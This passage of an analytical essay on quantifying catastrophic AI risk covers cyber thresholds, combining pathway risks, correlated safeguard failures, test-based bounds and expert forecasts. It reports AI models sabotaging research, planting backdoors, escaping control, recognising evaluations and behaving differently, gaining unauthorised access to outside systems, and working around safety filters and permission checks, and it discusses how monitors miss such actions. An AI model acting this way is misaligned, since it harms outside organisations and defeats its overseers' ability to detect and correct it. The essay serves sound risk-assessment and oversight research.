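Their proposed cyber limit is a capability threshold that doesn't use the dollar figures. The test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts set in advance. None of the listed models released before April 2026 completed it. That month GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both had crossed the limit before it was proposed. OpenAI added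 safeguards under its own threshold, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

The statistical rule for this limit doesn't do what Anterola and colleagues intend. To avoid relying on a single lucky result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is always enough to meet that requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. That may be acceptable, since one success shows that the model can complete the attack. The greater danger is a false negative. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would fail all ten about 60% of the time, so the number of attempts matters more than the type of interval.

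For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but decline to give a figure. Cybercrime is common enough for analysts to check at least some of their inputs against records. But there have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, nobody has observed how often the full sequence succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each stage, but analysts would have no attacks to test the result against.

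The available tests also cover the wrong parts of the problem. Models already do very well on questions about planning, while the main remaining obstacles are practical, such as obtaining materials and having hands-on skill. If every stage is necessary, raising an easy stage's chance of success from 80% to 100% increases the overall chance by only a quarter, whereas raising a hard stage's from 1% to 10% multiplies it by ten. In Anthropic's trials, which were closer to the full process, experts with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2.0. But the samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between the two results may be due to chance.

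Anthropic nevertheless published percentage ranges for novel weapons a month later. The two decisions are compatible because they serve different purposes. Anthropic was describing its own beliefs, and a range whose top is 400 times its bottom shows how uncertain they are. A limit that binds several companies has to produce the same result no matter who applies it, which a range that wide can't do.

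For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a limit based on the speed of AI progress rather than on deaths or dollars, because they see no feasible way to model how faster progress would cause harm. A company would reach the limit if its model made AI progress at least five times faster than the previous trend for at least three months. Speed is easier to measure than the resulting risk, although a company might not know it had crossed the limit until the three months were over.

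Misalignment is even harder to quantify because it has no pre-AI baseline. Murray and colleagues expected their method to extend to loss of control, but a SaferAI researcher later said the group was pursuing a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk.

### Dangers missing from the list

SaferAI's method favors attacks that have happened before, so it is likely to miss new ones. Murray and colleagues accept this for forecasts of about a year, reasoning that novel attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over that period. That argument is weaker for catastrophic risk, because a single novel attack could outweigh all the familiar ones.

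Nuclear engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment to trace how individual failures could combine into an accident. Murray and colleagues describe an adaptation for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that starts from the system instead of from past incidents. Analysts examine a model's capabilities, knowledge and access, and ask what harm could follow from each. They then trace the paths from each hazard to its consequences. An analyst who begins with a model's ability to operate laboratory equipment might find a danger that past attacks would not suggest.

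For each harmful scenario, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the chance that the capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. If these were 90%, 5% and 2%, the result would be 0.09%. They assign the result to a broad band instead of publishing a precise figure, then combine the band with a level of severity to give one of ten risk levels. The drawback is the number of scenarios, which Murray and colleagues call potentially overwhelming. Even a thorough search will also miss scenarios that its categories don't cover.

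In a proposal called "dark speculation," imaginative writers produce detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including ones without precedent. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and damage of each, which keeps a vivid story from getting more weight than its probability justifies.

This would make a list of dangers longer, but it wouldn't show that the list was complete. Underwriters usually work from records of past claims, which don't exist for these events, so their figures would also be judgements. The total could also depend on how the writers divided up their stories, since three versions of the same power-grid attack would count the risk three times unless somebody noticed the overlap. The process could still roughly indicate how much was missing. If the tenth round still produced dangers as serious as those in the first, the developer would have good reason to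 think its published total was too low.

### Three formats a developer could adopt now

A developer could use some of these ideas in its next report without waiting for better risk models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts estimates in words, on scales or in numbers. Three formats seem practical: a range spanning one order of magnitude, an upper bound with stated conditions, and numbers for the parts of the analysis with a rating in words for the whole.

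In the earlier invented case, experts put the annual chance of a chemical attack that kills more than 50 people at 0.3%. A developer using bands would publish "0.1–1%", which shows the rough size of the risk without suggesting a precise measurement. But the developer could let the risk rise from 0.12% to 0.9% without changing its report, while a trivial rise from 0.99% to 1.01% would move it up a band. Readers could also mistake a band, which is only a category, for a range of uncertainty. If the experts thought the true figure could be anywhere from 0.03% to 3%, the developer would need to name three bands, or readers would think it knew more than it did.

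An upper bound requires less knowledge. The developer might write that the chance is "below 1% a year, provided that the filters miss fewer than 2% of dangerous requests and nobody steals the model weights". It doesn't have to decide whether the chance is 0.01% or 0.5%, and an upper bound is often enough to compare the risk with a limit. Anterola and colleagues reach their firmest conclusion similarly, by showing that even a low estimate of the harm from public release is above their reference level. Outsiders can also monitor the conditions. If the filters began to miss 5% of dangerous requests, the claim would no longer apply, and the developer would have to say so.

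Readers may remember a conditional upper bound but forget its conditions. The developer should therefore also estimate how likely the conditions are to fail and how large the risk would be if they did. A cautious developer might also choose a bound so high that readers learn little from it, and a reader who sees "below 1%" in two successive reports can't tell whether the risk has changed.

The developer would publish figures for the parts of its risk estimate but describe the overall risk only in words. It would give the rate at which its filters miss harmful requests and its estimates of how many people want to carry out an attack and how many have the skill, then call the overall risk "low". This is the smallest change from current practice. It separates measured rates from guesses, and a chemist who knows nothing about filters can still challenge the estimate of how many people have the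 skill. Anthropic's ranges for novel weapons drew this kind of criticism.

A partial model doesn't show how the developer got from the parts to the verdict. Readers will probably multiply the figures themselves, which gives the wrong total if the factors depend on one another or if one is missing. Anthropic's ranges, for example, left out Claude's contribution. The developer can also keep its verdict at "low" while several of the parts get worse, because it has never said how much total risk counts as "low".

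The form of the estimate could vary with the danger. For ordinary cybercrime, a developer has enough data to publish a range of expected losses and revise it each year. For biological weapons, separate figures for each stage of an attack would at least show which stages nobody has tested. For misalignment, an upper bound may be the most a developer can offer, and readers would learn more from its conditions, such as the assumption that models can't deceive their monitors, than from the percentage.

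## How many small gaps add up

Readers can at least try to combine a developer's published figures for parts of its analysis, but they can't combine ratings in words. If a developer rates each of eight risks "very low", nobody can tell whether the combined risk is also very low, or whether it would be very low over five years.

The probabilities below are made up to illustrate the arithmetic, except where a source is named. None is an estimate of the risk from any company's models.

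### Eight routes to a catastrophe

Mowshowitz lists the eight pathways that Anthropic's argument about misalignment covers. A model could quietly hold back effort on safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, or poison those models' training data. It could copy itself out of the company and operate on its own, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

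Suppose each of the eight pathways has a 0.1% chance of leading to a catastrophe in the period that one report covers. If the pathways are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.999⁸, or about 99.2%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.8%.

Readers can put limits on the total risk without knowing how the pathways are related. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance from the most likely pathway, or higher than the sum of all eight. Here the range is from 0.1%, if the eight always happened together, to 0.8%, if no two could happen together.

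For misalignment, the total is probably somewhere inside that range, because most of the pathways require a model that has harmful aims and can hide them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the company has such a model, and no danger if it doesn't. If it does, each of the eight pathways has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each pathway still has an overall risk of 0.1%, but the total is 1% × (1 − 0.9⁸), or about 0.57%. If the chance of having such a model were 0.2% and each pathway then had a 50% chance, the total would be only about 0.2%.

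The expected number of catastrophes is the same in all these cases, 8 × 0.1%, or 0.008. When the pathways depend heavily on one another, a catastrophe is less likely, but if one happened, others probably would too. Anthropic defines its misalignment risk as expected harm, so it can add the terms of its formula without assuming they are independent. It must still assume that the harms add up, which may be wrong if one disaster leaves society less able to cope with the next.

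### Ten reports and five developers

The table extends the example to ten reporting periods, and then to five developers with similar models and safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, ten risk reports would cover two and a half to five years.

| What the total covers | Number of 0.1% risks | Total if all are independent | Range under any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pathways, one period, one developer | 8 | 0.8% | 0.1–0.8% |
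| The same over ten periods | 80 | 7.7% | 0.1–8% |
| The same for five developers | 400 | 33% | 0.1–40% |

All five developers could publish a rating of "very low" ten times, and each rating could fairly describe a 0.8% risk. But fifty risks of that size, if independent, add up to about a one-in-three chance of at least one catastrophe, which few people would call very low.

The 7.7% figure is based on the risk staying the same from one period to the next, which is unlikely when each report covers more capable models. If the risk started at 0.8% and grew by a quarter every period, the total over ten periods would be about 24%. If better safeguards halved it every period, the total would never go above about 1.6%.

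It also assumes that each period brings a fresh chance of disaster. That is reasonable for attacks by outsiders, since new attackers keep appearing, but less so for misalignment. There, a figure of 0.8% may mostly reflect uncertainty about one lasting fact, such as whether the company's training method produces dangerous hidden goals. Analysts might think there is a 1% chance that it does and, if so, an 80% chance of catastrophe in each period. Their figure for the first report would again be 0.8%, but their total for ten periods would be only about 1%. A single period without a catastrophe would lower their estimate of the chance that the method produces such goals from 1% to about 0.2%.

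Between these extremes, a 10% chance of a bad training method with an 8% risk per period would give a total of about 5.7%. A developer could help readers a great deal by explaining how much of its figure comes from risk that arises anew each period and how much from uncertainty about a lasting fact, such as whether the training method is bad. The explanation would have to cover new models too, because a change in training can revive doubts that earlier experience seemed to have settled.

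The step from one developer to five is even less certain. Companies use similar training methods and run similar tests, so a flaw at one is likely to exist at the others, which would bring the total below 33%. If all five companies include the same would-be attackers in their estimates, adding the estimates also counts those attackers five times. But the developers may not be equally careful, so applying the most careful company's figure to all five could make the total too low.

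Anthropic's definition of absolute risk requires a calculation like this. In the example, a developer whose own risk is 0.8% per period would have to report an absolute risk of about 3.9% for five independent companies.

### Safeguards that fail together

Dependence between pathways makes a catastrophe less likely when any one of them would be enough to cause it, but dependence between safeguards makes a catastrophe more likely when all of them have to fail.

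Suppose an attack has to get past three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or 0.1%. If the same attacks defeat all of them, all three fail 10% of the time, a hundred times as often. They could also all fail less than 0.1% of the time if engineers designed each safeguard to catch what the others miss.

Reliability engineers often handle the cases in between with the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. They assume that a share of each safeguard's failures, written β, comes from a cause that disables all the safeguards at once, and that the other failures are independent. If each of three safeguards fails with probability p, then approximately:

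Chance that all three fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

If p is 10% and a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared, the chance that all the safeguards fail together is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. That is nearly eleven times the figure for independent safeguards, and the shared cause accounts for about 93% of it.

Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality would therefore help very little, lowering the beta-factor figure only from 1.07% to 1.01%. If the safeguards were independent, it would cut the figure from 0.1% to 0.01%. Halving β, the share of common failures, would help much more, lowering the beta-factor figure from 1.07% to 0.59%. Readers can't estimate β from a developer's grades of "moderate" or "strong" for each safeguard, or from failure rates measured separately. The developer would have to test the safeguards together, and Anthropic acknowledged in February that it hadn't tested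 its monitors end to end.

The model is crude, since a real fault might disable two safeguards out of three, and the value of β is a guess without a long record of failures. But common causes do occur at AI companies. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic's contractor conversations went without biological-weapons filters for eleven months because one setting, meant only for internal use, turned off both the blocking of dangerous content and the logging. About 50,000 contractors were involved, and Anthropic didn't discover the problem until April 2026. Logs are one way a company might notice that a filter isn't working. Multiplying the chance of a filter failure by the chance of a logging failure would have badly underestimated the chance of both happening together.

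Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the company's tests. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The same outside partner built all four tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so one layer of protection was already missing when the isolation failed. In an estimate of how often isolation fails, these incidents count as closer to one failure than to four.

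The search for incidents also had gaps. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and it contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing other Claude models. If they share a blind spot, the reviewer could overlook the other model's mistakes.

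Repetition can also work in a developer's favor. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would have to think about causing harm so often that monitors would catch it at least once. With a 10% chance of detection per attempt, monitors would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 independent attempts. But if there is a 20% chance that the monitors can't recognize this kind of misbehavior at all, the figure falls to about 80%, and further attempts would not raise it above that. Mowshowitz raises a related doubt, that dangerous misalignment might look the same as the milder kinds Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

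### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write in symbols the same correction for a flawed argument that Bloomfield and Rushby use:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety analysis provides only the probability of a catastrophe if the analysis's argument is sound. In the paper's main example, a report puts that probability at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The reader should then put the total chance of the catastrophe at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

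The earlier example of an AI developer put the risk at 0.01% if its analysis was right and 5% if it was mistaken. Suppose the chance of a mistake is only 1%, instead of 10%:

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% = about 0.06%

The total is still six times the argument's figure, and more than four fifths of it comes from the chance of a mistake. If the developer improved its safeguards until the argument's figure fell to 0.001%, the total would fall only to about 0.051%. Halving the chance of a mistake would reduce the total to about 0.035%, so the developer would gain more here from checking its reasoning than from improving its safeguards.

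A 1% chance of a serious flaw may be an underestimate. Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide. Researchers studying a large database of biomedical articles estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower bound on serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Simple slips are more common. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

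Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the chance of a flaw in an argument by looking separately at its theory, its model and its calculations. In Anthropic's case, the theory might include the assumption that current models can't do much complicated reasoning without writing it down, and the model would include the list of eight pathways. If analysts were 99% sure of the theory, 95% sure that the model was adequate given the theory, and 99% sure of the calculations, they could be only about 93% sure of the whole argument. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk would be about 0.35%, or 35 times the argument's own estimate.

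Anthropic's own reports suggest that flaws are not rare. METR found the February argument about automated research inadequate. Anthropic also gave its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons two months before it discovered the problem with the contractors' filters, so any part of that rating that relied on filters covering those conversations was mistaken.

But the risk can be low even if the safety argument is flawed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, though METR thought it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. So 5% may be too high for the risk when the argument fails. If it were 0.5%, the total in the example would be about 0.015% instead of 0.06%.

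The correction matters only when the argument's risk estimate is very low. A 1% chance of a flaw that would raise the risk to 5% increases an estimate of 0.01% to about 0.06%, but increases an estimate of 2% to only about 2.03%. A reader told only that the risk is "low" can't tell which case applies, and so doesn't know whether to look for errors in the argument or ask for better safeguards.

Particle physics provides an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist at a conference in Oxford put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper objects that the chance of an error in such a figure is much greater than the figure itself. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the physics was wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in that case, the total would be one in a trillion,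 which is still tiny but 10²⁸ times the original number.

Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument can reduce this extra risk. Suppose a developer has two arguments for the 0.01% figure, each with a 1% chance of being unsound, and either is enough to establish it. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.01%, and the total risk falls from 0.06% to about 0.0105%. The second argument still helps a great deal if it is only partly independent. If a tenth of the flaws are common to both, the total is about 0.015% under the beta-factor model.

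Outside reviews can serve the same purpose, depending on what the reviewers get to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could find weak reasoning in it but had little chance of finding a problem that Anthropic had missed or left out. For its November review, METR also had extensive non-public data, which made its check more independent.

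### Putting numbers on Anthropic's adjectives

Anthropic's August formula multiplies probability, expected harm and the fraction unmitigated. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic calls occurrence "very unlikely" and describes the harm as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two readers could reasonably interpret those words as follows:

| Reader | Probability of occurrence | Fraction unmitigated | Product |
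|---|---|---|---|
| More reassured | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Less reassured | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

The products differ by a factor of 125, mostly because the two readings of "very unlikely" differ by a factor of 50. The readings of "somewhat likely" differ by a factor of only 2.5. Anthropic did not rate the expected harm, but both readers would multiply their products by the same amount. If the harm were a million deaths, the first reader would expect 200 deaths and the second 25,000.

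Anthropic builds its "very unlikely" claim from four weaker ones, which makes 5% a less strained reading of the phrase than it might seem. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and also based on its alignment assessment. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with adversarially designed training, and also based on the training processes for the models in question.

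Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what these four claims could establish together. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and takes "unlikely" to mean evidence that divides the odds by four and "somewhat unlikely" to mean evidence that divides them by two. If the four lines of evidence are independent, the odds become 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If they all repeat the same evidence, only the strongest counts and the result is 20%. To reach 0.1%, the reader would have to treat the evidence as independent and start from a probability of about 6% instead of even odds. The four lines overlap somewhat, because a model that could hide its aims from Anthropic's tests would weaken several of them at once.

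### Guesses in, guesses out

All these totals depend on guesses about the individual risks. If each of the 400 risks in the earlier table were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the total would be 0.4% instead of 33%. If each were 1%, the total would be 98%. The 33% is therefore not evidence of how dangerous AI is, and a campaigner or a company could get almost any total by choosing the inputs. A published total could also seem more precise than it is, which critics of numerical estimates warn about.

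*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a partial answer by comparison with the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who worried about the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. In risk management, probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and come from experts' qualitative assessments. People still have to use them when doing nothing is also a choice, as it is for a company deciding whether to release a model. This argument justifies using rough probabilities to make a decision, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

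Some of the results don't depend on the guesses. The combined risk from several pathways can't exceed the sum of their separate risks, and safeguards that share a weakness are less effective together than their separate failure rates suggest. The factor of 125 doesn't depend on the true level of misalignment risk. It measures the range of risks the wording allows, and Anthropic could reduce it by stating what it means by "very unlikely", even as a broad range.

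We can also start with a total risk that society might accept and calculate how low each pathway's risk would have to be. To guarantee a total below 1% across eight pathways, ten periods and five developers, however the risks depend on one another, the average risk per pathway, per period and per developer would have to be below 1% ÷ 400, or one in 40,000. A developer that considers a higher figure safe would have to explain which risks overlap and why. A developer that can't estimate a pathway's risk could still say whether "very low" is supposed to mean less than one in 40,000.

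## Whether the estimates can be checked

Even if a developer stated that "very low" means less than one in 40,000, critics could object that nobody could ever show that the figure is wrong. The catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, and one outcome reveals little about how probable it was.

The objection that the estimates can't be checked is largely right for the total risk. It would take about 156 years without a catastrophe to favor an estimate of 0.1% a year over one of 2% by 20 to 1. But developers calculate the total from other quantities, and they can gather evidence on some of these within weeks or months, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request or how many serious incidents a company discovers in a year.

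### How much a clean record can show

Suppose testers run n trials and see no failures. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.03% after 10,000. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n. The bound means that if the true rate were higher, a record this clean would have been less than 5% likely. It doesn't mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be lower.

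For a catastrophe, each trial is a year, so a clean record could support an estimate of 0.1% a year only after 3,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini studied this problem for critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that a requirement for some safety-critical systems to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour prompted the work. Under the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than three centuries.

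They also calculated what an observer could reasonably conclude from a shorter record. Someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, and then watches a system run for t hours without failing, should put the chance that it survives another s hours at t ÷ (t + s). After one year without failure, the chance of a second is therefore only 50%. The observer would need 999 years without failure to be 99.9% sure of the next. Someone with good reasons for optimism could reach that confidence sooner, but most of it would come from those reasons and not from the record.

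Testing safeguards separately doesn't show how often they all fail together. A few thousand trials of each could establish that three filters each miss about 1% of attacks. If their failures were independent, the three together would miss only one attack in a million, but testers would need about three million trials of the whole set to confirm that.

AI developers can at least run many tests easily. A company that has scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of trouble can manage three million requests to a filter. It is harder to make the trials independent and representative. Three million rewordings of the same ten requests are not independent, because a filter that misses one wording will probably miss many of the others.

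### Models that recognize tests

Trials are representative if they resemble the conditions of real use. Engineers can run representative trials of a circuit board because it works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. But an AI model might detect a test and behave differently.

If a model recognizes a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the other tests provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test. After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is therefore 3/((1 − r)n) rather than 3/n. A million clean tests would support a failure rate below about one in 333,000 if the model recognized none of them, but only one in 3,300 if it recognized 99%. If it recognized them all, no number of tests would establish a bound. The developer also doesn't know r, because a model can recognize a test without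 writing that down.

In an experiment that Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. On one coding test, the model cheated significantly less when the setup presented the test as an evaluation of cheating, and it often reasoned that it was being tested for honest work. The same change in setup had made little difference before the training. In its August risk report, Anthropic says its argument about misalignment is limited by the possibility that its models recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

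Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Claude models attacked real organizations after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. Believing that it is being tested can therefore make a model behave worse as well as better, so a developer can't assume that test results err in any particular direction.

The rate of bad behavior also depends heavily on which situations the testers include. Claude models attacked outside organizations in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. None of these figures measures how often the models would behave this way with ordinary customers. Anthropic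 says that building evaluations representative of a model's behavior in use is an open research problem.

Monitoring real use avoids part of this difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks inside the company, or started other agents with those checks turned off. But the count includes only behavior that the monitors recognized. It may also omit the situations that matter most. Mowshowitz expects capable models to attempt some strategies only once they are likely to work, so even a long record of real use before then would contain no examples of them.

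### What forecasters predict

Researchers can also ask people with good forecasting records to estimate the risk, then check their answers to questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times that of the general forecasters. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 12% by 2100 and the general forecasters' was about 2%.

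Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The general forecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. This result alone favors the experts' view of AI progress by almost 4 to 1. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The more accurate participants also didn't differ noticeably from the less accurate ones in their views about existential risk, so the results didn't settle which group to believe.

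The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the panel's answers with AI models' forecasts on a new dashboard. The dashboard uses the median forecast of four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. On the dashboard, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe is one whose proximate cause was AI. The institute asked the panel a similar question.

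| Forecasters | Date | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, general forecasters | 2022 | – | – | About 2% |
| Tournament, AI experts | 2022 | – | – | 12% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. That range probably understates the uncertainty. All four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic and were trained on much of the same text, so they may share errors. They are also forecasting the dangers of systems like themselves.

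The institute trusts AI forecasts mainly because a model matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its benchmark in July 2026. But a benchmark can only score questions whose outcomes are known, and none of those outcomes involves an AI catastrophe on this scale. The dashboard shows a 0.01% chance of such a catastrophe within 12 months, so almost all the risk it forecasts by 2030 comes after the first year. A year without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether its forecasts are too high or too low.

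These forecasts also can't be used to check a developer's risk report directly. Their threshold for a catastrophe is 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, whereas California's definition starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. The forecasts also cover every developer's AI, including systems that don't exist yet. They could still set an upper limit on the risk of a catastrophe that large. If there is a 0.01% chance that any AI causes one within a year, one company's models can't have a greater chance of causing one in that year. But this limit doesn't apply to smaller catastrophes, such as a chemical attack that kills 60 people.

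Even specialists can mistake what a forecast refers to. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going very badly with AI, but the institute's announcement describes this as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

### Indirect ways to score an estimate

Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, while a forecast of 20% gets 0.64. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

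The Brier score is of little use for very small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 2% receive penalties of 0.000001 and 0.0004. If one does happen, the penalties are 0.998 and 0.960, which are also close, even though the second forecast is 20 times the first. A logarithmic score depends on the ratio between the probabilities, so it would separate the two forecasts clearly, but only if a catastrophe happened.

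Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so a year of them could reveal a difference between two analysts' views that a century without catastrophes would not. Suppose one analyst expects a company's models to break into an outside system once a year, and another expects six break-ins a year. If seven happen in a year and the incidents are independent, that result is about 1,900 times as probable on the second analyst's view as on the first's.

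The analysts would still have to judge how often a near miss would turn into a catastrophe. Seven break-ins a year would imply an annual risk of about 0.7% if one in 1,000 led to catastrophe, but about 0.007% if one in 100,000 did. The count also depends on how hard people look, so a company that never searched its records could report no near misses.

Forecasters can address part of the first problem by saying in advance how an observable result would change their estimate. The dashboard's models forecast the top score in March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with a median of 176. If the score is higher, at the 75th percentile of their predictions, they forecast that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high, or about 0.67% instead of 0.47%. Anyone will be able to check the score in March 2027, but not whether 1.42 was the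 right factor.

Researchers can also test the parts of a risk model. Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk includes the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent, which depends partly on how well the company monitors its models. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage of Anthropic's monitoring reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two sets of tests it also discarded most of the real problems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's analysis on rud.is, adds that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses.

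A monitor's coverage matters as much as its accuracy. Anthropic's monitors read only about 0.2% of some internal traffic. If each harmful action in that traffic had an independent 0.2% chance of being read, a model would have to take about 1,500 of them for the monitors to have a 95% chance of reading at least one.

Anthropic tested whether its safeguards would have stopped the three cybersecurity incidents it had studied in depth. The filters that block dangerous actions in its coding products would have stopped two of them. With only three cases, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 99%. A newer monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. That failure is more informative than the filters' success rate because it reveals a weakness that could affect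 many other cases.

When a question is unlikely to be answered soon, researchers can reward forecasters for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. In this method, called reciprocal scoring, two groups work separately, and each person's score depends on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If participants expect the other group to weigh the evidence well, their best strategy is to do the same. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2021, tested it on questions that did resolve and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from people scored on the outcomes.

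Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreeing with one another, even when they are all wrong. Before April 2026, outside forecasters could not have known that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors. A contractor who noticed and raised their forecast would have scored worse for it. The method can produce careful judgements from public evidence, but it discourages forecasters from using private evidence, which may matter most for judging one company's safeguards.

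### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons to "low" because the discovery of that filter failure showed that an assumption behind the rating was wrong. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's admission that its February analysis "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic thought someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

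Anthropic changed the rating without finding evidence of harm. Claude Sonnet 5 examined every message people sent during the period for the company and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from such tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the 3/n rule, even with a clean sample of 30, up to a tenth of the transcripts it was drawn from could contain problems. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 flagging the right conversations.

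Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the failure increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it concluded that other safeguards were more likely to have similar faults it didn't know about. That is a sensible reason to raise an estimate without waiting for an attack.

### Attacks that went unnoticed

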